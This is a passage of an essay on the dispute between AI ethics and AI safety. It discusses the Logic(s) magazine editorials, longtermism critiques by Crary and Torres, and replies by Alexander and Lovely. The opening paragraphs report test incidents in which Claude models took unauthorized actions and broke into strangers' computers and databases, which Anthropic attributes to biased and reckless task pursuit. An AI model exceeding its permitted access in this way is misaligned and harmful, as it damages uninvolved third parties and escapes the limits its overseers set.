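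Anthropic owned the model in all of these reruns, so ownership can't explain why it attacked in some and stopped in others. Anthropic also had no evident interest in breaking into a stranger's database. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later attributed them to misalignment as well, saying the models were biased in how they read evidence and reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the models were not rebelling against Anthropic. They still did harm it had not asked for, and it had not foreseen that harm from its checks before release.

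The problem also occurred when a government body ran the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model again took unauthorized actions. This only partly tests the ownership explanation, because a private company had still built and trained the model.

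Abdurahman wrote the editorial long before these incidents, so we can only infer how it would apply to them. Abdurahman would probably say that human choices caused them. A company chose to build models that can break into computers and to test them with their safeguards off, and it relied on a partner's set-up, all at the risk of strangers who had not agreed to it. Much of this is correct, and Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

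Whether the mass movement prevents this kind of failure depends on what it does after it wins. If it stops companies from building such systems, it prevents the failure without anyone having to understand the cause. If it takes over the companies and keeps building the systems, for better purposes and with fairer pay, it inherits the models' bias and recklessness. The editorial allows for either course, since Abdurahman wants some technologies refused but also hopes for "fugitive technologies" that serve people's freedom.

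### Häggström's case for an alliance

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that the two fields should work together. He admits that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety. In his reading of the literature, calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

He replies to the usual complaint about distraction that attention isn't necessarily fixed, since worry about one danger can make people take AI's other effects more seriously. He cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after extinction made headlines, though other causes may have contributed. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. These studies give reason to doubt confident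 claims that discussing safety deprives AI ethics of attention and resources, but they don't establish that it helps.

Häggström sees accelerationism, the view that the main danger is too much caution and regulation, as the natural opponent of both fields. He ends with the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that the leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs, so neither camp will get what it wants until somebody solves this problem. A company that can't reliably stop its model from attacking strangers will also have trouble stopping it from discriminating.

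The argument works less well for Abdurahman than for the ethics researchers Häggström has in mind. A company needs to control its model to make its product less biased, but someone who thinks the company shouldn't have that power may find a perfectly controlled model more frightening. Häggström reports a related suspicion from the philosopher Émile Torres that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström concedes that this suspicion has some support, because the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety while racing ahead.

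An alliance would be easier on a narrower issue, the right of outsiders to inspect what companies build. Gebru asked for independent research and protection for employees who speak up. After the four incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and let its staff share confidential information. This resembles what Gebru wanted, but METR's access depended on the company's agreement, initially for eight weeks, and METR had no legal right to it.

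## The 2023 relaunch: doom, philanthropy and longtermism

The new editors opened their first issue of Logic(s) with *The Rain*, an editorial against gloom. It is signed "The Editors", but its writer refers to "no text zone", a poem in the same issue, as their own. That poem is by Abdurahman, the editor in chief, who evidently wrote at least part of the editorial.

The first edition came out on 17 May 2023, according to its contents page, Logic(s)'s *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The editorial came out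 before that statement, so it can't be a reply to it, though Incite's September date for the issue could make it look like one. The editorial doesn't mention the open letter.

### Doom as advertising

The editors promise "something very different than counting up falling sky Chicken Little style". In the nursery tale, Chicken Little tells everyone that the sky is falling after an acorn lands on her head. The joke is at least as much about AI ethics as about people in AI safety who fear extinction, because the editors attribute the doom to "corporate tech and many of its critics", and the critics they discuss document discrimination.

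The editors accuse the leaders of a highly concentrated industry of presenting their products as sentient robots about to bring the apocalypse. Critics who push back end up "debunking the 'AI hype' while at the same time elevating and disseminating it". An article explaining that a chatbot will not become sentient and kill us still draws attention to the chatbot, and the company has far more money to repeat the original claim. The editors draw on the scholar Sun-ha Hong's 2022 essay "Predictions without Futures", which describes faith in technological change as "exempt from disillusionment". If one product disappoints, believers move their hopes to the next.

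This is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own product, since a frightening product also sounds powerful. But to judge whether the fear is right, we would need evidence that doesn't come from the seller, and the editorial gives none in either direction. The danger also doesn't depend on sentience, since the Claude models that broke into strangers' computers during Anthropic's tests did so without needing to be sentient.

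The editorial comes closest to a technical question of AI safety in discussing the "black box". Engineers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular output, which worries safety researchers because they can't be sure what the network will do next. The editors compare this with how Europeans once wrote about Africa as the "dark continent", and point out that people who worry about algorithms rarely worry about the data annotators in the global South. That is often true, but the two problems need separate solutions, because paying annotators more would not help engineers understand the network.

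### Why the editors doubt that listing harms is enough

People often answer talk of a future apocalypse by pointing to those whom AI is harming now. The editors ask whether setting detailed evidence of racial harm against "white tech bros' speculative fiction" does "anything to fundamentally challenge the modernist symbolic order". They clearly doubt it. Their reasons appear in several texts, and the better ones can be stated without the phrase "modernist symbolic order".

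In their description of *Issue 22*, Logic(s)'s editors reject the idea that race is mainly "a site for enumerating harms that can be subsequently extinguished". They think race shapes how people build and use AI systems, so correcting a system's errors leaves most of the problem unsolved. Suppose border police use a face recognition system that misidentifies 10 percent of dark-skinned travellers and 1 percent of light-skinned ones. Critics publish the figures, and the supplier lowers the first rate to 1 percent. The disparity is gone, but the police now have a better tool for watching the people whom the critics wanted to protect.

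They also worry that injuries to the people on the list will become evidence in an argument between other people. Before the relaunch, Abdurahman and Wang objected to treating the poor as "a site of harm for outsiders to examine" and said they wanted to use poor people's own ideas. "The Rain" adds that in the hurry of a crisis, the Black body becomes "a justifiable tool to reach for".

However, the magazine kept publishing evidence of harm. Smith's report on prison mail appeared in the same issue as "The Rain". The contents page of the next issue, Logic(s)'s *policy*, lists a study by the American Civil Liberties Union of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score phone calls alleging child abuse. The study examined how the county had overstated the tool's usefulness. A family disputing such a score in court needs that sort of evidence more than a new story about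 itself. So the editors are best understood as saying that documentation is not enough, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it is useless.

The editors want to add "other stories", an idea they take from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued in a conversation with Alagraa that it isn't enough to organise the state differently and that Black people must tell different stories about their origins. Some of the issue's examples are far from policy, such as Şerife Wong's essay contrasting OpenAI's image generator DALL-E with the Islamic art of illuminating books. Others are practical, such as an interview in which the spokesperson of a Philippine campaign describes how trade unions, farmers, fishermen and technologists resisted compulsory SIM card registration. The editors also ask critics to work out what form of governance they would want after a system has gone,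 a question that much criticism of technology never addresses.

All this takes time, and the issue's motto, "move slow and heal things", reverses Facebook's old slogan, "move fast and break things". The open letter also sought time, but it asked the laboratories to stop. The editors are asking their own side to slow down, which does nothing to slow OpenAI. If a dangerous system is three years away and a movement needs ten to decide what it wants, the movement will be too late. If no such system is coming, people who rush will have needlessly given up the chance to think. The editors write as if no such system is coming, but don't argue for it. Many people in AI safety think one is coming soon, and agreement about racism or corporate power would not settle that question.

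### What the later issues add

In the next editorial, for the *Policy* issue, Abdurahman and Ghoshal call the "technoprophet" a major American export, referring to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hong reported for the issue from a trade fair in Seoul, where South Koreans received Altman as a god-like figure. Abdurahman and Ghoshal don't discuss whether any of the prophecies might come true.

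The dangers they do discuss are weapons tested on Palestinians and Tigrayans, fascist movements that share methods across borders, and India's use of a national identity database against Muslims and the poor. They also note that engineers resent what they see as a chorus of "apocalyptic critics" complaining about the genocides those engineers have abetted. "Nonetheless, we remain unmoved," they write. The editors had renounced "doomsday hand-wringing" a few months earlier but were content to be called apocalyptic here, so they had evidently never objected to grave warnings as such.

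In their description of issue 21, Abdurahman and colleagues object to terms that describe weapons as sentient and autonomous. This is a sensible worry about responsibility, because if people say the drone "decided" to fire, the officer who sent it can deny having chosen the target.

The descriptions of issues 21 to 23 don't mention extinction or loss of control over AI. Individual articles might, most likely Hong's report or an explainer in issue 20 on how language models work and their limits. Issue 19 includes a science fiction story by Edward Ongweso Jr. in which a sentient, artificial fungus threatens people, but the scientists who meet it are also a threat.

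### Grants and their conditions

Abdurahman and Wang thought that relying on subscriptions had limited whom Logic could publish, because poor and marginalised writers need better pay and more help from editors. In "The Rain" the editors announced that Logic had "some money now" through a multi-year grant from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and a gift from Omidyar. Henry Ford's family made its money in cars, John D. MacArthur in insurance and Pierre Omidyar by founding eBay.

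The editors used the money to pay contributors above the market rate and to hire fact-checkers and copy editors. By March 2024, Logic(s) had added more than 25 people to its team that year. Readers could hardly have paid for all this. The magazine now charges $22.50 for a printed issue. If it pays $1,000 for each of 25 pieces, it has to sell more than 1,100 copies to cover the contributors' fees, before paying for editing or printing.

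The 2021 editorial had warned against corporate-funded initiatives, but the Ford Foundation paying for a magazine about Google is different from Google paying for research on its own ethics. Omidyar's gift is harder to reconcile with that warning, because his fortune came from the technology industry.

"The Rain" objects to short-term funding, university politics and "conditional funding mechanisms", which the editors believe kill new publications or stop them from printing the truth. They do not object to philanthropy itself. A grant that lasts several years and leaves the editors alone would meet their standard, whoever made the fortune behind it.

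There is some evidence that they did feel free. They thank the staff at Columbia, but in the same paragraph they call the university the largest real estate holder in New York City and accuse it of dispossessing its neighbours. The following issue, published while the magazine was still based at Columbia, included a letter from Abdurahman on "the Genocide in Gaza". This doesn't prove that the funders had no influence, because readers don't know which articles the editors decided not to commission.

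Incite promised administrative and other support for three years and hoped to make the magazine self-sustaining. By the "Land" issue in 2025, the editors were asking readers for donations again. The three years were nearly over by then, so the split from Columbia may not have been about anything the magazine published. The editors didn't give a reason. The episode shows that a funder can set no conditions and fully respect an editor's independence, yet still determine whether there is a next issue by deciding whether to renew its support.

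### Whether the magazine named effective altruism

Neither "The Rain" nor the editorial of issue 20 names effective altruism, longtermism or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of both. The descriptions of issues 21 to 23 don't either. Web searches turn up no statement by Abdurahman about these movements, though a search can easily miss a podcast or a deleted post.

Tarnoff has put the text of issues 1 to 18, from the founders' years, online as a dataset that begins with the opening editorial by Fingal and colleagues. Searching it for a few words would show whether any contributor discussed effective altruism before 2023. Until somebody does that, it would be rash to say that Logic never mentioned the subject.

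The new editors almost certainly knew about the subject. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, had gone bankrupt in November 2022. In the same month as "The Rain", Current Affairs, another left-wing American magazine, published an interview with Torres titled *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023).

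Perhaps the Logic(s) editors kept quiet about the movement on purpose, since they thought attacking an idea helps to spread it. But they did name Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon. It is just as likely that they didn't think the movement important enough to mention.

People sympathetic to AI ethics don't all share one view of longtermism either. AlgorithmWatch, which works mostly on present harms, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve attention. It also finds gaps in how both movements deal with AI's social and political effects. Nothing the Logic(s) editors published shows whether they share this view or hold a much harsher one.

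### Crary against longtermism

The philosopher Crary (2023) sets out the harsher view in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She has no connection with the editorials. She names Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded effective altruism, as her opponents.

According to Crary, longtermism begins with the idea that the right action is the one with the best outcome, usually measured in wellbeing. It adds that every extra person with a good enough life makes the world better. It also holds that trillions of people could live in the future and that we live at a uniquely dangerous time, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction now would be an enormous achievement. Crary thinks this reasoning could justify "almost any means", including steps that killed millions, though she acknowledges that not all longtermists contemplate such steps.

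She rejects the method the argument starts from. To understand an injustice, she says, we need to know its history and how institutions keep it going, and adding up wellbeing from "the point of view of the universe" discards that information. She therefore also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's milder proposal to drop the fixation on extinction and go back to relieving poverty. Her main example is climate change, which Ord and MacAskill rank below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, although it is already killing people, many of them in groups that have long suffered injustice.

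The Logic(s) editors share some of this. They distrust inventories of suffering, and Abdurahman and Ghoshal quote the scholar Christina Sharpe's line that "Black life is riven by the inventory". They also think urgency makes people treat others as tools, which is close to Crary's fear about what longtermists might excuse. But they don't discuss the moral value of future people in either editorial, so neither editorial supports her case against longtermism as a theory.

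That argument is weaker against people who fear AI because of the danger to people alive today. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion of them, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, though Crary might object to that calculation too.

Crary and the Logic(s) editors disagree about philanthropy. She reports that FTX's charitable fund had committed about $36 million to organisations with which MacAskill was affiliated, but she calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow". She objects that rich foundations shape public life without answering to voters, while tax exemptions take huge sums out of public funds. Her objection would apply even to an honest foundation that attached no conditions to its grants. In a footnote she connects it to an older debate about the political damage done by the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. If she is right, the Logic(s) editors should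 have been uneasy about taking Ford's money, and "The Rain" shows no sign that they were.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

Gebru, whose dismissal by Google prompted the 2021 editorial, later wrote a paper with Torres about the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and several of the other movements imagine that our descendants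 will spread through space or live as software.

Torres explained the argument on a podcast hosted by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Profit explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI companies, but in Torres's view it explains half or less of why those companies exist. Torres says DeepMind's founders started the company because they believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or destruction, and that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. Torres spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety.

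The claim about the companies is plausible as history, but the link to eugenics is weaker. Crary's best evidence for it is that some prominent longtermists favour biological enhancement, and that Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", thinks avoiding catastrophe may require transforming human nature. This evidence concerns some longtermists and has little to do with an effective altruist who buys malaria nets. Even a complete history of these ideas and companies would not show whether a superintelligent system could escape control.

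The magazine does make arguments of this kind. Issue 19 includes an essay by Meredith Whittaker that connects Charles Babbage's calculating engines, and through them modern computing, to the management of enslaved workers on plantations. But Whittaker's account is about employers who wanted control over labour, which fits the editors' view that AI serves profit and racial hierarchy. Torres thinks that explaining AI by profit leaves out at least half of the story. So the editorials don't support the eugenics thesis, and their view of what drives AI companies is in tension with it.

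Torres conceded on the podcast that the left may lack a comparably compelling vision of the future, and the editors' "other stories" look like an attempt to supply one. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue that included the paper, told Hendrix that she would rather not compete over grand visions and wanted AI built for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease.

### Alexander and Lovely in reply

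Scott Alexander's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019) answers Crary's argument about money, though it predates her article and responds to other critics. He points out that Zuckerberg was criticized far more for giving $100 million to schools in Newark than for buying a $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe. If the public treats donors this way, he argues, billionaires will learn to buy estates instead of giving. He estimates that the Gates Foundation has saved about ten million lives, so even a small fall in such giving could do more harm than the criticism does good.

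Alexander uses an example that should be awkward for an abolitionist magazine to answer the objection that voters should decide how the money is spent. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna pay for bail and for campaigns to reform the bail system. One charity they support found that 92 percent of suspects without help plead guilty, while more than half of those who get enough help to reach trial would have all charges dropped. Alexander argues that if the government took this money in tax, it would spend it on prosecutors and prison guards.

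He exaggerates. By his own figure, American governments spend $100 billion a year on the penal system, including prisons. The federal government spent about $4.4 trillion in 2019, so even if it had paid the full $100 billion, only about two cents of an average tax dollar would have gone to the penal system. Still, almost none of the dollar would have gone to bail reform, and that is enough for his argument.

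But the same freedom also protects everything else donors choose to fund. Moskovitz co-founded Open Philanthropy, which has longtermism as one of its main causes, and a reader who likes his spending on bail but dislikes his spending on AI safety has no vote on either. The Logic(s) editors' practice partly supports Alexander's position, since they took foundation money for work that neither the government nor their subscribers would have paid for. They never said that this made large private fortunes acceptable.

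In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Garrison Lovely takes up the other half of the dispute from the left. He treats extinction as a serious possibility and as a question about power, because some of the world's richest men may be deciding humanity's fate. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession".

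Logic's founders asked in 2017 who builds technology and which futures it rules out, and Lovely's article asks the same questions about human extinction. The editorials support his view of who should decide, but not his view that the danger is serious. His examples also show what "The Rain" misses when it treats apocalyptic talk from the industry as a way of selling products. Page and Sutton were saying that they could accept a future without human beings, not trying to frighten customers, and debunking the hype would not change their minds.
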